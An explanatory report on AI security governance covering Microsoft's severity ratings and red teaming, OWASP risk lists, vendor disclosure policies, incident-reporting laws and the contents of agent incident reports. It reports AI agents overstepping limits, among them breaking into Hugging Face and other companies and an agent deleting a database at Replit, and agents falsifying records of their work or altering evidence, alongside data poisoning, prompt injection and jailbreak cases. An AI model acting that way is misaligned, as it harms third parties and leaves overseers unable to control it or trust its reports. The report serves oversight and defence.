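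As part of this procedure, the guidance tells teams to list news stories about attacks on similar products and work out what the same attacks would do to their own. But the guidance relies mainly on research papers. It calls data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning because standard defences were lacking and many teams trained on unchecked public data. It gives no count of attacks to support this ranking.

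The catalogue behind the guidance names one public incident, Tay, as an example of poisoning. Tay is weak support because there is little documentation that users poisoned its training data. The question about users' input is still a good one, because spammers had tried to mislead Gmail's filter this way.

Suppose somebody submits thousands of copies of a legitimate antivirus program as malware, hoping that Microsoft's detector will learn to block it. Staff first classify the problem as data poisoning, because the attacker corrupted the training data rather than just disguising a file. They then ask whether he had a particular target. He did, so Marshall and colleagues rate the flaw Critical. If he had only wanted to make the detector less reliable in general, they would rate it Important, one level lower.

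The guidance then suggests that staff isolate the false samples and retrain the model, or return to an earlier version. To catch the next attempt, they can check the training data daily for sudden changes and reject samples that make the model worse.

The rating depends on the attacker's aim, which staff may never learn. For example, nobody knows why someone uploaded the mutated ransomware to VirusTotal. The bug bar, also by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), covers only deliberate behaviour, although the catalogue it follows includes accidents. The bug bar would not have covered the badly configured malware filter in the survey by Grosse and colleagues, even though the damage resembled poisoning.

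In August 2023, Microsoft (2023) added three AI categories to its severity ratings, saying it wanted to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework. One category is inference manipulation, in which someone influences individual answers without changing the model. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

More recently, Microsoft has advised teams to start with what they want to protect, such as users' safety and the integrity of an agent's actions, before considering attacks. A team that followed this advice should think of a deletion like the one at Replit, even though no attacker was involved. In February, Microsoft (2026) described a wider expansion of its development process to cover AI.

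For agents that use tools, Microsoft recommends least privilege and confirmation of high-risk actions, and refers readers to guidance from the security organisation OWASP. Both precautions would probably have helped at Replit or Amazon, but neither case necessarily prompted them, and least privilege is much older than AI agents.

### Red teams beyond the model

The two Microsoft exercises in MITRE's early collection were attempts to make a model misjudge its input. Microsoft formed an AI red team in 2018, and the team at first looked for ordinary security flaws and ways to evade models. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team's work expanded as the company released products that could write, draw and hold conversations. By the time the paper came out, the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100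 products.

The team first considers what a product can do and where people will use it, then who might cause harm, including ordinary users with no bad intentions. In one exercise, testers played people in emotional distress to see how a chatbot replied. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of a boss and a secretary without specifying anyone's sex. This kind of test needs many pictures from the same request, because a single picture of a male boss would not establish a pattern.

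The team also tested deliberate abuse by connecting a language model to speech software to see whether the two together could carry out a scam by voice. A tester who looked only for flaws in the model's code would have missed this danger, because each part could work as intended. Another exercise found an ordinary flaw, an outdated component in a video-processing tool that could have let an attacker reach internal systems.

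Bullwinkel and colleagues draw mostly on these tests and cite Apruzzese and colleagues to argue that attackers don't need to compute gradients. Their report is good evidence that the team's work had widened, but much weaker evidence of how often Microsoft's products fail, because it describes only five cases in detail and Microsoft chose them.

The wider scope also makes results harder to judge. Two testers can agree on whether an attacker reached a private file but may disagree about whether a reply to a grieving person was harmful. Software can send thousands of variations of a request, but the team still relied on people to decide which harms mattered and to interpret unusual answers.

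### Incidents in OWASP's lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit known for its list of the ten most important security risks in web applications. In 2023 it published a similar list for applications that use language models. Contributors proposed 43 risks and narrowed them to ten by vote, so the list reflected their judgement rather than a count of incidents.

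The 2025 edition uses incidents mainly as illustrations. Its entry on misinformation cites Air Canada's chatbot and warns that attackers can register package names that models invent, a danger researchers had demonstrated.

OWASP's list for agents, published in December 2025, relies more on recent cases and comes with a tracker of exploits and incidents. It uses EchoLeak to show how an attacker can redirect an agent, and Replit's deletion to show the danger of running unreviewed code. The deletion did real damage, but EchoLeak was only a demonstrated weakness.

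The lists have influenced how people report flaws. Piao and colleagues found that HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which handle flaw reports for other companies, had added OWASP's language-model list to their categories. A researcher can therefore select an AI flaw on the form, even if the company receiving the report has never said whether it accepts such flaws.

### Which flaws AI vendors accept

A disclosure policy sets out how outsiders can report security flaws to a company and which flaws the company wants to hear about. Some companies also pay for valid reports, an arrangement called a bug bounty. Piao and colleagues examined 264 companies whose products depend substantially on AI. They found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reports, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI in their policies.

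Those that did mention AI treated different flaws very differently:

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model stealing | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies usually accepted reports of flaws that exposed data or threatened their own property. They were much more likely to exclude reports of false or offensive answers and of prompts that bypassed a model's restrictions.

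They gave practical reasons for this. Google said jailbreaking affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Meta excluded results that nobody could reproduce consistently. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". A bounty works best when an engineer can reproduce the fault and fix it, but a single false answer may be impossible to reproduce or fix.

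Piao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody expects a spell-checker's maker to stop it from correcting abusive letters. But they say the vendors' statements suggest that companies are selling products they know they can never fully fix. They compare this to the older software industry's habit of releasing a product first and securing it later.

They also compared the policies with the 320 incidents they had linked to 47 of the vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, yet only 5 per cent of all the vendors accepted reports about such problems. The gap is real, but the first figure is a share of incidents and the second a share of vendors, and public reports probably overstate how common content problems are compared with model stealing.

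The researchers recommend that companies track harmful content through separate channels and share data with outside researchers, but they don't insist that companies pay for reports of it. That seems a reasonable compromise, provided somebody acts on the reports. Eight vendors offered a separate channel but no reward. Companies can fix some harmful output, as xAI showed when it said it would stop Grok from undressing people in photographs.

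Research and incidents both came well before most of these policies. Academics published the first model-stealing attack in 2016, for example, but no vendor said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. This order doesn't show what persuaded the companies. Three of the nine most active vendors linked to academic work, but the reasons companies gave for excluding flaws were mostly about reproducing, measuring and fixing them.

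About two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI also promised researchers some legal protection, compared with 18 per cent of the others. This matters to people who test AI products, because American law can leave them unsure whether a test counts as unauthorised access.

### Who must report an incident

A disclosure policy invites outsiders to tell a company about a problem. Reporting laws require the company to tell a public authority. The main duties in Europe, California and New York differ in whom they cover and how quickly a report is due:

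| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | AI Office | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
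| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | The same incidents as in California | A state office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition includes indirect harm but excludes near misses.

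Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for another. It is therefore unclear how much reporting Article 73 will produce before those dates.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Pustozerova and colleagues note that, under the code, companies have to collect some information before an incident because investigators can't reconstruct everything afterwards.

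SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, if this leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, and the third is loss of control over a model, if this causes death or injury. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

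The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but New York then adopted California's definition. Both this definition and the EU's describe general kinds of harm, without naming any incident or piece of research. They can therefore cover events that nobody has seen yet, but it is harder to tell whether an unusual case qualifies.

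### Whether an agent's break-in would count

The intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face is a useful test of these laws. It was clearly serious, but it injured nobody and doesn't closely resemble the disasters legislators had in mind.

Article 73 would probably not have covered the incident, because OpenAI was testing models internally and was not supplying a high-risk system. Even for a company that was supplying one, Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the duty to report depends on harm, not on whether somebody has compromised a system. An agent could enter a hospital's network and leave without causing a reportable incident if it did none of the four kinds of harm.

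Article 55 is a better fit, mainly because the code of practice sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks. The main doubt is which models the duty covers, because OpenAI had never intended to release the one that did most of the damage. If the duty applied, the five days would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI learned of its models' involvement.

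This case doesn't fit the first three kinds of incident in SB 53, because it involved no death, injury or catastrophe. It might fit the fourth, which covers deception, because many of the agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their work. The law excludes deception in a test designed to produce it, but this test was designed to produce hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. OpenAI or the state would still have to decide whether the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

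If the case did qualify, it would be because the agents tried to deceive OpenAI, not because they broke into Hugging Face. In the three break-ins by Claude, the model generally treated the real companies as part of an exercise, and Anthropic did not report that Claude had tried to deceive it. Those cases would probably fall outside SB 53, although the victims also suffered unauthorised access. The outcome would be the same under the RAISE Act, which uses the same definition.

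In Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before the company discovered the break-ins, so shorter deadlines would not have solved the main problem. These four duties also require companies to report to authorities, not victims, though other laws, such as those on personal data, may require them to notify the people affected.

Some researchers want mandatory reports of every incident and near miss. That would cover these break-ins and might reveal small problems that together become serious, but it would also create more work for companies and the officials who read the reports. A narrower rule would require a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to an outside system, even if no one can yet show harm.

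### What a report on an agent should contain

A report also has to explain what happened, which is harder for agents than for most software. One input and one answer can explain a misread photograph, but an agent may take hundreds of steps. Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts from universities and industry what a security report on an agent should contain. The researchers cite incidents, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic, but based their list of contents mainly on the experts' views and on research. They call the list preliminary and leave open which items should be mandatory.

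An incident report on an AI agent should start with its tool calls, because an agent acts through its tools. The report should list which tools were available, which ones the agent used, what it sent to each and what came back. In the Replit case, such a record would show whether the database queries really came back empty before the deletion. Outsiders have only the agent's own explanation that they did.

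The experts also want a record of everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory. Such a record could show whether Summer Yue's instruction not to delete her email was missing from OpenClaw's summary of the conversation, or was in the summary but the model didn't follow it. A better summary could have helped only in the first case.

Incident reports need to record both the permissions an agent was meant to have and those it had at the time. A report on Amazon's outage that gave only Kiro's normal approval rule would have left out the broader access it actually had.

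When one person or agent delegates a task to another, the report should trace the chain back to whoever started it and say whose identity the agent used at each step. In the theft from Grok's wallet, Bankr's bot received a command from Grok's account, but the request had come from a stranger. If several agents worked together, investigators also need the messages they exchanged, which were essential for understanding the attack on Hugging Face.

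*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* shows that public information about the EchoLeak case isn't enough to tell whether Copilot failed to recognise the email's instructions as hostile, or recognised them and followed them anyway. A better detector might fix the first fault but not the second. To find out which happened, investigators would need the model's reasoning, the prompts it received along the way and documents describing Microsoft's defences before and after the fix.

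Under the paper's proposal, a company's report would include the model's version, basic facts about the tools and a log with private details removed. The company would keep the complete logs and show them to investigators if the case justified it.

### The risks of keeping the evidence

Complete logs contain private data that an attacker might want to steal, so companies often delete them early. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, in 2025 Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Some Anthropic and OpenAI customers could arrange for the companies to store nothing.

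The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, which companies must keep for at least six months, but it doesn't specifically require those logs to cover tool calls, memory or delegation. Suppose an attacker plants a false entry in an agent's memory in January and the agent acts on it in August. A company that deletes its logs after six months would have a record of the harm, but not of how the entry got there. Keeping logs longer only for agents that handle money or other sensitive matters would reduce this problem without storing everybody's data for years.

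The experts' list also includes the tokens an agent uses to log in to other services. Investigators need to know which token the agent used, but anyone who stole a log containing working tokens could use them to access those services. A company could instead record a label for each token and keep the token itself somewhere safer.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a company just to force it to disclose confidential information in its incident report. Publishing only totals would help, but a competitor could manipulate those too. Suppose an authority publishes the total for a category only if the category has at least five reports. A competitor could file four false reports in a rare category. If the total then appears, the competitor knows that at least one other company has reported such an incident.

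An agent may also alter the evidence, as some of OpenAI's agents did. If investigators use AI to read the logs, that AI could be misled too, because a log of a prompt injection may contain the text that misled the first agent.

Fear of disclosure can discourage companies from reporting. To counter this, European aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with protection from punishment, and it removes identifying details from reports. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI. AI reports may be harder to keep anonymous, though, because so few companies build the largest models that a description of the model or the test could identify the company.
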